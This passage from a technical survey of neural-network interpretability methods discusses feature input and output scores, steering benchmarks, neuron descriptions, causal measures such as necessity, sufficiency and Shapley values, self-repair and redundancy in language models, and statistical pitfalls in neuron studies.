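One feature in an early layer projects onto variants of the word "primary" and is most active on that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost 0. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". The feature apparently marks what the current word is, and later layers use that to predict the next one. A feature in a late layer projects onto variants of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about hair.

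These two are typical of their layers. In a sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite. Features in the layers between had low scores on both measures. Few features scored highly on both.

A low input score means only that the tokens that activate a feature differ from those it projects onto. The feature can still have a clear trigger. For example, a feature that is active on "zebra" and promotes "stripes" would have an input score of 0.

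The output score is useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to make a model write about a chosen concept. Arad and colleagues generated short texts with each feature amplified and counted how often the feature's top 20 tokens appeared. These tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random didn't raise the average. However, this test counts the same tokens that define the output score, so some improvement is expected.

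AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It uses another language model to judge whether a text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table shows the average scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
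| Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9-fold in one layer and 1.2-fold in the other. The filter also drops concepts whose features score poorly, while the other methods were still tested on those concepts.

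The definitions of both scores apply to MLP neurons without change, and the pattern across layers probably holds for them too. Arad and colleagues cite work by Lad and colleagues, who found that neurons that promote coherent sets of tokens appeared after about half of the model's depth. The steering results are less likely to carry over, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to use for steering one concept alone.

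The output score also depends on an extreme intervention, which adds the feature at ten times the activation of the most active feature at that point. This is far more than a feature would normally contribute, so a high score shows what the feature can make the model say but doesn't measure how much it affects ordinary text.

### Describing both sides

Automatic methods for labelling neurons usually show a language model the texts that activate a neuron most and ask it for a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with two methods that use the output instead. VocabProj gives the labelling model the top and bottom 50 tokens of the projection. TokenChange runs the network on 32 random snippets of text with the neuron fixed at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. TokenChange includes indirect effects because it intervenes on the running network,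 while VocabProj uses only the weights.

They tested the resulting descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, a language model received three sets of texts, one written with this neuron amplified and two with other neurons amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

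The study covered thousands of autoencoder features and 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the neurons, 86% of descriptions from activating texts passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. This test is lenient, since an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. The output-based methods did better on the output test for every model and type of component. Combining the raw input and output evidence usually worked better than any single method.

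Descriptions of what MLP components do to the output are still weak, though. Guessing would pass the output test 33% of the time, and the best methods passed 45% to 50% of the time for MLP components and about 66% for residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP components are harder to steer with because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 autoencoder features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

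In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison with an agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own tests. For each feature, the agent proposes what activates the feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. It checks the first proposal with prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not, which guards against overly broad labels. It checks the second by altering the feature and recording which logits rise and fall. It then revises any proposal that failed, for up to ten rounds.

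Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues used a language model to help sort these features by how their two descriptions were related.

| Relation between the two sides | Share of features | Example: active on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
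| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | the word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Choosing between the first two rows is a matter of judgment. Another feature in the middle group is active on legal citations and promotes "Code" and "statutes", which some people would call the same concept. This may be why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found more agreement. The figure in the last row is probably too low, because a language model can find a connection between almost any two ideas. Even so, in both studies a label based only on the activating text would have missed or misstated what most of the features promote.

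Liu and colleagues also used their descriptions to choose features for steering, on 500 AxBench concepts in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over different numbers of features kept, this method scored 23% higher than using no selection and 31% higher than selecting by output score. This implies that selecting by output score was slightly worse than not selecting at all, so the benefit that Arad and colleagues found in the 9B model may not extend to other models.

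### How much of the effect comes from the strongest activations

Labels based on the most activating inputs have another weakness: those inputs may account for very little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each feature map to zero in turn and recorded the effect on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The effect combined the change in accuracy with the change in loss, each as a share of the network's total. They then sorted the images by the map's average activation and calculated

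top impact = sum of absolute effects on the most activating images / sum over all images

If every image contributed equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total. The table shows the average over all feature maps and the separate averages for the first and last groups of layers.

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
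| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 most activating images have nearly eight times as much effect per image as the average, but they are so few that they account for only 1.5% of the total effect. Zero ablation may exaggerate their share, because it hardly changes activations that are already near zero.

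This matters partly because a neuron's weaker activations don't always have the same meaning as its stronger ones. One feature map in the last group of layers is most active on pictures of snow and skiing, and moderately active on dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at the top 15 images would miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to the whole range of its activations.

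### Choice probability and intersection information

Neuroscientists have long had to connect what a neuron responds to with what an animal does, usually without being able to read the connections between neurons. Two of their statistics combine the stimulus, the neuron's activity and the animal's resulting decision.

Choice probability applies to tasks with two possible choices. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, define it in the same way as the AUC, but with the animal's choice in place of the class of the input:

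choice probability = P(activity when choosing A > activity when choosing B)

Researchers often compute it from trials that all use the same ambiguous stimulus. Otherwise, a neuron that only tracks the stimulus would get a high value, because the stimulus also affects the choice.

The example network always gives the same answer to the same input, so we need to add noise to measure choice probability. Suppose the right answer depends on a bit s, and the network's input c is a reading of s that is wrong 10% of the time, so c varies even when s is fixed. The network answers "yes" exactly when c = 1, and h₁, h₂ and h₄ are all equal to c. All three therefore have a choice probability of 1, although h₄ has no influence on the answer. Holding s fixed doesn't reveal this, because h₄ copies the noise in c as well as the signal.

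Real values are much lower, averaging about 0.55 in one classic study of cells that respond to motion. According to Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, the value depends mainly on how strongly a cell's activity correlates with that of the other cells in its group, and is a poor measure of the cell's own contribution. Two cubic millimetres of cortex can contain more than 100,000 neurons, so if only a few of them determined the decision, an electrode would be unlikely to keep landing on those few.

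A sensory neuron's activity can also predict a choice without causing it, if an animal that already leans towards one answer sends signals back to its sensory neurons. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, separated sensory signals from choice signals in monkeys judging their own movement. Neurons in two brain areas had superficially similar responses, but these mostly reflected sensory input in one area and the choice in the other.

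*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) points out that neural activity can contain information about both the stimulus and the animal's choice without helping the animal choose correctly. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations depends on the stimulus, but the animal's choice depends only on their difference. A researcher could then predict both the stimulus and the choice from recordings of the pair, even though the animal uses none of the information about the stimulus to choose.

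Their remedy is intersection information. In its simplest form, it is the probability that, on a single trial, an observer could work out the stimulus from the neuron and the animal also chooses correctly:

intersection information = P(stimulus decoded correctly and choice correct)

We compare this with the value expected if the two were unrelated at any given stimulus. In the noisy version of the example network, h₄ reveals s correctly 90% of the time, and the network is right 90% of the time. If these were unrelated, both would happen on 81% of trials. But they always happen together, so the intersection information is 0.9.

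Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, developed a version in bits that doesn't depend on a particular way of decoding the stimulus. For a stimulus S, neural activity R and choice A, it is

II = min { shared information of S and R about A, shared information of R and A about S }

"Shared" means information that either of the two variables would provide alone. Taking the smaller value ensures that II can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables, and that it is 0 for a neuron that carries no information about the stimulus. II is 0 bits for h₃ and 0.53 bits for h₁ and h₄, the latter being all the information c contains about s. *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural recordings, includes this version of II.

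So h₄ gets the highest possible score on a statistic designed to find the information that a decision uses. Panzeri and colleagues anticipate this case, in which a neuron only receives a copy of information that reaches the decision by another route. Recording every neuron involved might let researchers tell the copy from the original, but not when the two are identical.

Intervention can separate what a neuron responds to from what it causes. Panzeri and colleagues propose imposing activity on a neuron and counting how often the choice matches the stimulus that this activity would normally indicate. If we set h₄ to 0 or 1 at random, the network's answer matches the value we set half the time, which is chance. For h₁, the answer matches three quarters of the time. They differ only when we set h₁ to 0 while h₂ is 1.

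They also argue that intervention isn't enough without recordings, because the imposed activity may almost never occur naturally. They recommend weighting the results by how often each pattern occurs. In the example network, h₃ is always 1 in normal use, so the large effect of setting it to 0 would get no weight.

Experiments on the lateral intraparietal area of the monkey brain show that even an intervention can be hard to interpret. Neurons there appear to accumulate evidence while the monkey decides which way a set of dots is moving. Yet *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes an experiment in which silencing them had no effect on such decisions, as if they were copies like h₄. A later study, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, reports that silencing this area does impair decisions,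 but that the impairment is then compensated for. Neurons that seem to do nothing when silenced may therefore be more like h₁, which affects the answer but has a substitute.

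## Neurons that are necessary, sufficient or replaceable

In the example network, setting h₁ to zero changes no answers because h₂ does the same work. The importance of h₁ depends on which of three questions we ask: whether the answer requires h₁, whether h₁ can change the answer, or how much credit h₁ deserves relative to the other neurons. Each question has its own statistic.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

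The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in 1999. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) states them for a cause x and an effect y, each of which either occurs or doesn't. A prime means that an event doesn't occur, and a subscript shows what an intervention imposes, so y′ₓ′ means that y would not occur if x were prevented.

- The probability of necessity is the chance that y would not have occurred without x, given that both occurred: PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y).
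- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that x would have produced y, given that neither occurred: PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′).
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that y would occur with x and would not occur without it: PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′).

To apply PN and PS to a neuron, we choose two activations to compare and an answer to explain. In the example network, let x be an activation of 1, x′ an activation of 0 and y the answer "yes". When c = 1, the network answers "yes" and would still do so if h₁ were 0, because S would be 3. The PN of h₁ is therefore 0. When c = 0, the network answers "no", but setting h₁ to 1 raises S from 2 to 3 and changes the answer to "yes", so the PS of h₁ is 1.

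| Neuron | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| h₃ | 1 | undefined | 1/2 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

h₁ and h₂ are necessary as a pair, but neither is necessary alone. Setting both to zero turns every "yes" into a "no", which flips half of all answers. The PS of h₃ is undefined because h₃ is never 0 in normal operation.

The three probabilities satisfy PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS. For h₁, this gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, and for h₃ it gives ½ · 1 + 0 = ½. A neuron that is only sufficient can therefore have the same PNS as one that is only necessary.

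In medicine and law, researchers have to estimate PN from groups of people. Tian and Pearl show that this works under two assumptions: nothing else influences both x and y, and x never prevents y. Then

PN = 1 − P(y | x′) / P(y | x)

If 3% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill and 1% of other people do, PN is 2/3. Courts have often treated a more than doubled risk as grounds for legal responsibility, because PN then exceeds one half. For h₄, the formula gives a PN of 1, because the network never answers "yes" when h₄ is 0, but the true value is 0. The first assumption is false here, since c determines both h₄ and the answer. In a neural network, one can measure PN directly by intervening.

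### Sufficient with the rest of the network, or alone

Researchers also describe circuits in language models as necessary or sufficient. A circuit is a set of components that they think carries out some task. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone retains it. The whole model meets both conditions, so researchers learn little from them unless the circuit is also small.

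*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a different test of sufficiency, closer to Pearl's. It changes a component's activations and measures how much the model's preference between two continuations shifts. It uses this test partly because it is hard to decide what to ablate around a single component.

The two tests can disagree. In the example network, h₁ is sufficient in Pearl's sense, because switching it on turns a "no" into a "yes". But if we keep h₁ and set all the other neurons to zero, S never exceeds 1 and the network never answers "yes". h₁ was sufficient only because h₃ supplied 2 points.

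### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. Applied to a network, it starts with every neuron removed and puts them back one at a time. A neuron's value is the average gain in performance when it is added, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(neurons added before i, and i) − V(neurons added before i)]

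Here V is the performance with only those neurons intact. In the example network, let V be accuracy, with missing neurons set to zero. With all four missing, S is 0 and the network always answers "no", so its accuracy is 1/2. Accuracy rises to 1 once h₃ and at least one of h₁ and h₂ are present. In every order, a single neuron completes this combination and gains 1/2, while the others gain nothing. Since h₄ never does so, we can leave it out and list the orders of the other three:

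| Order | Neuron that raises accuracy |
|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₃ |
| h₂, h₁, h₃ | h₃ |
| h₁, h₃, h₂ | h₃ |
| h₂, h₃, h₁ | h₃ |
| h₃, h₁, h₂ | h₁ |
| h₃, h₂, h₁ | h₂ |

The Shapley value of h₃ is therefore 4/6 · 1/2 = 1/3. For h₁ and h₂ it is 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12 each, and for h₄ it is 0. The four values add up to 1/2, the whole gain in accuracy.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied this method to image classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou chose it because it is the only way of dividing up the performance that has three properties. A neuron that never changes performance gets 0, and two neurons that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, such as accuracy at two hospitals, each neuron's value is the sum of its values under those two measures.

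These properties don't specify how to remove a neuron. Ghorbani and Zou replace its output with its mean. In the example network, setting all four neurons to their means gives S = 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3, so the network always outputs "yes" and its accuracy is 1/2. Restoring either h₁ or h₂ makes S 2.5 or 3.5, depending on c, and every output is then correct. The Shapley values are 1/4 for h₁ and h₂, and 0 for h₃, which had the highest value when we replaced outputs with zeros.

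A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, so an exact calculation is impossible for large n. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put the network's feature maps in a random order.
2. Remove them one after another, and record how much performance falls each time.
3. Stop when performance drops below a chosen level, and count the remaining maps as contributing nothing in this order.
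4. Repeat with new orders and average the results for each map. After a while, sample only those maps that might or might not belong to the top 100, and leave the clear cases alone.

Stopping early and concentrating on the unclear cases each reduced the work by a factor of about ten. In Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 feature maps, removing the ten maps with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random maps made no difference. The method therefore finds groups of maps that are necessary for the classifier's accuracy.

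A Shapley value is an average over many combinations of neurons, so it doesn't show how the neurons work together. Suppose two neurons are copies, and either one is enough for the full performance of 1. Whichever is added first raises performance by 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaged over both orders, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose that both are needed. Whichever is added second raises performance by 1, so each again has a value of 1/2. The values are the same even though removing one neuron has no effect in the first case and reduces performance to 0 in the second.

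The average also gives a lot of weight to badly damaged networks. A neuron is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so about half of the gains in the average are measured in networks missing more than half of their neurons. These networks may be in states that no natural input would produce.

### Copies, compensation and cancellation

Removing one neuron can have little effect for three reasons. Another neuron may already perform the same function, a later neuron may change its activation to compensate, or the neuron's effects may cancel out before they reach the output.

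Three tiny networks show the difference. In each, a neuron h has activation 1 and a partner k also feeds into the output.

- Copies: k is 1 regardless of h, and the output is h + k, capped at 1.
- Compensation: k = ReLU(1 − h), and the output is h + k.
- Cancellation: k = h, and the output is h − k.

| | Copies | Compensation | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output, h set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
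| Change in output, k set to zero | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Change in output, both set to zero | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Activation of k when h is set to zero | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Removing h alone can't distinguish these cases. Removing both neurons distinguishes cancellation from the other two cases, and recording k while h is removed distinguishes copies from compensation. Cancellation can also occur within a group, if removing one member raises the margin and removing another lowers it.

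### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both compensation and cancellation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer directly contributed to the logit of the original answer.

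"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which one attention layer's contribution was removed and a later attention layer partly made up for the loss by contributing more than before. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less when the attention layer's contribution was removed.

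Because of these reactions, ablating a layer usually had a smaller effect than its direct contribution would suggest. One might expect a larger effect, since ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. The model was trained without dropout, so the smaller effect can't be explained by components being removed during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and at ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

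self-repair = total change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Self-repair is the same as the indirect effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

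Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalization, the step through which entropy neurons act. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

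This calculation doesn't respond to the loss of a particular function, so "repair" is a slightly misleading word for it. The result also depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the scale fell on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes, and erase less when the head is missing. These neurons varied between prompts, so a single-neuron experiment on one prompt could miss the neurons involved on another.

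More recent work shows that cancellation is common even in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If these additions were equally long, the later layer would undo a fifth of what the earlier one had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, so GPT-2 results on cancellation may not hold for newer models.

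To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the earlier layer's addition. When they doubled it, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing addition, especially early in the model. They caution that removing a layer's addition creates a state that doesn't occur naturally, and that the compensation seen then may have a separate cause.

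The correction also depends on direction. The next layer removed about one unit for every unit added along some directions, but amplified the addition along others. If a neuron's output vector lies along a direction that the next layer cancels, the neuron could be very active and still have little effect on the answer. But these three studies measured heads or whole layers, so they don't show how often this happens to single neurons.

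### Six neurons that promote words after "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied redundancy among MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used activation times gradient to find the most influential neurons in each layer on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then tested each group on new prompts, altering neurons only at the last token.

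A group counted as necessary if setting it to zero changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. It counted as sufficient if keeping it while zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed them by no more than 0.2. Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the group, also had to change the probabilities by at least 0.7, because any group would pass the sufficiency test in layers that have little effect on the probabilities. At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

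In these tests, Shilov and colleagues always kept a few neurons influential on a large share of prompts. These neurons may resemble h₃, which h₁ needs to produce a "yes".

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". The table shows the median KL divergence over 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

| MLP neurons set to zero in the six layers | KL divergence |
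|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four that are widely influential | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six | 0.05 |

The six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons in total, and ten of them are enough to preserve most predictions. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, so some of that damage must come from what the other neurons add when the six are missing.

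Shilov and colleagues then kept each of the 64 possible subsets of the six neurons in turn, on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. With none of the six kept, the average KL divergence was 4.56. The neuron in layer 14 was the strongest by itself, reducing the divergence to 0.68. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including that one, made almost no difference, and the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20.

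They describe this as "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other. The experiment measured only the output, so it doesn't show whether the later neurons were already contributing enough or became more active when the earlier ones were missing.

Not every neuron is redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A researcher who knows that a group is necessary therefore can't infer whether its individual neurons are.

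### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz used two-step questions to study how much of a group of neurons is needed to change a model's answer. For the question about the killer in *The Lion King*, the intermediate step is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz tested whether changing 12 MLP neurons could make each of three small models stop at the intermediate step.

For each question, Yavuz copied activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question, at the last token. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons as in the capital-city experiment, but used the effect of patching instead of zeroing, and measured it only for the 300 neurons with the highest gradient estimates. Yavuz then patched each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 and counted an answer as flipped when the intermediate answer's logit exceeded the correct answer's.

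| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions studied | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median size | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neurons | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Median fall in margin, same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
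| Median fall in margin, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The full group was rarely needed. For eight of the 28 flipped answers, a single neuron was enough, and for 17, either of two separate subsets could flip the answer. So when changing a group of neurons changes the answer, this shows that the group is sufficient for the change, in Pearl's sense, but not that the group or each neuron in it is necessary.

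The effects built up gradually. Summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.84 to 0.90. On average, subsets had about 20% less effect than the sum, so the neurons' effects overlapped somewhat. Only about 1% of pairs clearly departed from additivity, although the calculations were too coarse to detect small interactions.

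When Yavuz rephrased a question, the ranking of neuron subsets by effect stayed nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The same neurons had far less effect on other questions, even with activations taken from those questions' own first steps. In the capital-city experiment, the effects did carry over to new questions.

The neurons don't simply store the intermediate answer, though. Patching in their activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba". But patching from the matching first step did raise the logit of the intermediate answer, by a median of 4.1.

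Yavuz also noticed that separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with an original margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one of the models.

Part of this may be arithmetic. If the neurons' effects added up and all pushed in the same direction, two separate subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the margin. A larger margin makes that condition harder to meet, whatever roles the neurons play.

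The samples are small, with at most 11 questions per model, many of them shared across the three models. The selection also favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the margin alone and didn't check what text they would make the model write. Yavuz did check four subsets of Qwen3-1.7B's neurons on the Lion King question, and all four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

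### Models that collapse when a few units are set to zero

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a striking example of joint necessity. The researchers searched 21 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of units whose removal would ruin the model. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked units to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

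This took between 3 and 45 units, depending on the model. In Gemma 7B, zeroing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 · 10²¹. Most of the units were in the output projections of MLP blocks. They appear to be coordinates of the blocks' output rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense.

For two models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four units they had found. The table shows the range of perplexities for subsets of each size.

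| Units set to zero | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

An experiment that removed one unit at a time would have found nothing remarkable. Removing three units did only moderate harm, but removing the fourth as well made the model collapse. In the other 19 models, the search removed units only in ranked order, so the sets it found may include units that aren't needed for the collapse.

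The table shows that any one of the four units was enough to prevent collapse, which suggests that they can substitute for one another, as h₁ and h₂ do. Qin and colleagues instead interpret the result as cooperation in a tightly coupled circuit, where each unit's function depends on the others. If that were so, removing one unit would disable the rest.

Removing such units from three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters reduced their scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and mathematics. But the models had stopped writing readable text, and one answered every question with a string of backslashes. Several of the tests accepted only answers in a fixed format, so a score of zero on them shows that the model couldn't express an answer, but not whether it could still do the reasoning. Because the removal damaged every ability tested, it is also poor evidence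 that these units have a specific role in language.

In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues multiplied the units' activations by various factors, instead of only setting them to zero, and measured perplexity. This gives a better idea of what the units contribute.

| Activations multiplied by | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
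| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving the activations did little harm, and reversing their sign did far less harm than setting them to zero. If later layers responded to these units in proportion to their activations, reversing the sign would change the output twice as much as zeroing. The models seem to depend mainly on the activations being large in magnitude, and much less on their exact value or sign.

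This makes the units look more like h₃ than like h₁. The same three units emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for 16 different texts in five languages, as we would expect if every input requires them. Qin and colleagues suggest a possible link to attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They didn't test that link. They also didn't try mean ablation or resampling, which would show whether the units supply only a constant, as h₃ does.

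## Measurement noise, thresholds and control groups

Researchers who call certain neurons "the neurons for" some behaviour usually start by scoring every neuron in the model. They then alter the neurons with the highest scores and look for a change in the output. But among hundreds of thousands of scores, some will be high by chance, and altering almost any group of neurons changes the output a little.

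### Sampling error

Suppose altering a neuron changes 0.1% of a model's answers. In a test on 1,000 random inputs, the chance of seeing no change is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A researcher who sees no change can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, since at that rate about 5% of such tests would show no change. With a true rate of 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

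Continuous measures such as the margin get more information out of each run, but they have sampling error too. The standard error of an average effect is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the effect across inputs and n is the number of inputs. If a neuron lowers the margin by 0.01 on average and s is 0.5, the standard error with 1,000 inputs is 0.016, which is larger than the effect. With 10,000 inputs it is 0.005.

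Selecting the neurons with the highest measured effects also exaggerates those effects. If none of 250,000 neurons had any effect and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the highest measured effect would still be about 4.5 standard errors above zero. To avoid this bias, researchers can select neurons using one set of inputs and measure their effects on another, as Arora and colleagues did with their 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

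### Testing many neurons at once

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. The small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 250,880 MLP neurons. If none of them had an effect, testing each one at the 5% level would give about 12,500 false positives. If 500 neurons did have an effect and all of them tested significant, they would make up only about 4% of the significant results.

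A permutation test uses the data themselves to work out what chance alone would produce. To test whether a neuron's activation is higher for class A than for class B, one shuffles the class labels and counts how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real ones do. Suppose the activations are 5, 6 and 7 for class A and 1, 2 and 3 for class B. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six inputs to class A, and only the real one gives a difference in means of 4, so the p-value is 1/20. With larger samples, researchers try N random shuffles instead:

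p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + N)

The added 1s count the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be 0. A causal effect has no class labels to shuffle, so one can instead swap the results with and without the alteration on randomly chosen inputs. Each swap reverses the sign of the effect on that input.

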